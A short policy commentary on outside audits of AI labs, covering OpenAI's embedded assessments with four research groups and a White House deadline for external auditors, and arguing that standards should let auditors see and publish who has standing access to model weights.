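OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. That scope therefore determines whether a group can examine access to weights. All four are known mainly for studying how models behave or work internally, and auditing a permission system takes different skills.

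The White House has set a deadline for a broader kind of audit. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have an agreed standard. The commitments are voluntary, and it is undecided whether the standards will cover access to weights or what the auditors may publish. If the standards cover access to weights, they should require companies to give auditors the full export of permissions and allow the auditors to publish how many people and programs have a standing path to the weights.
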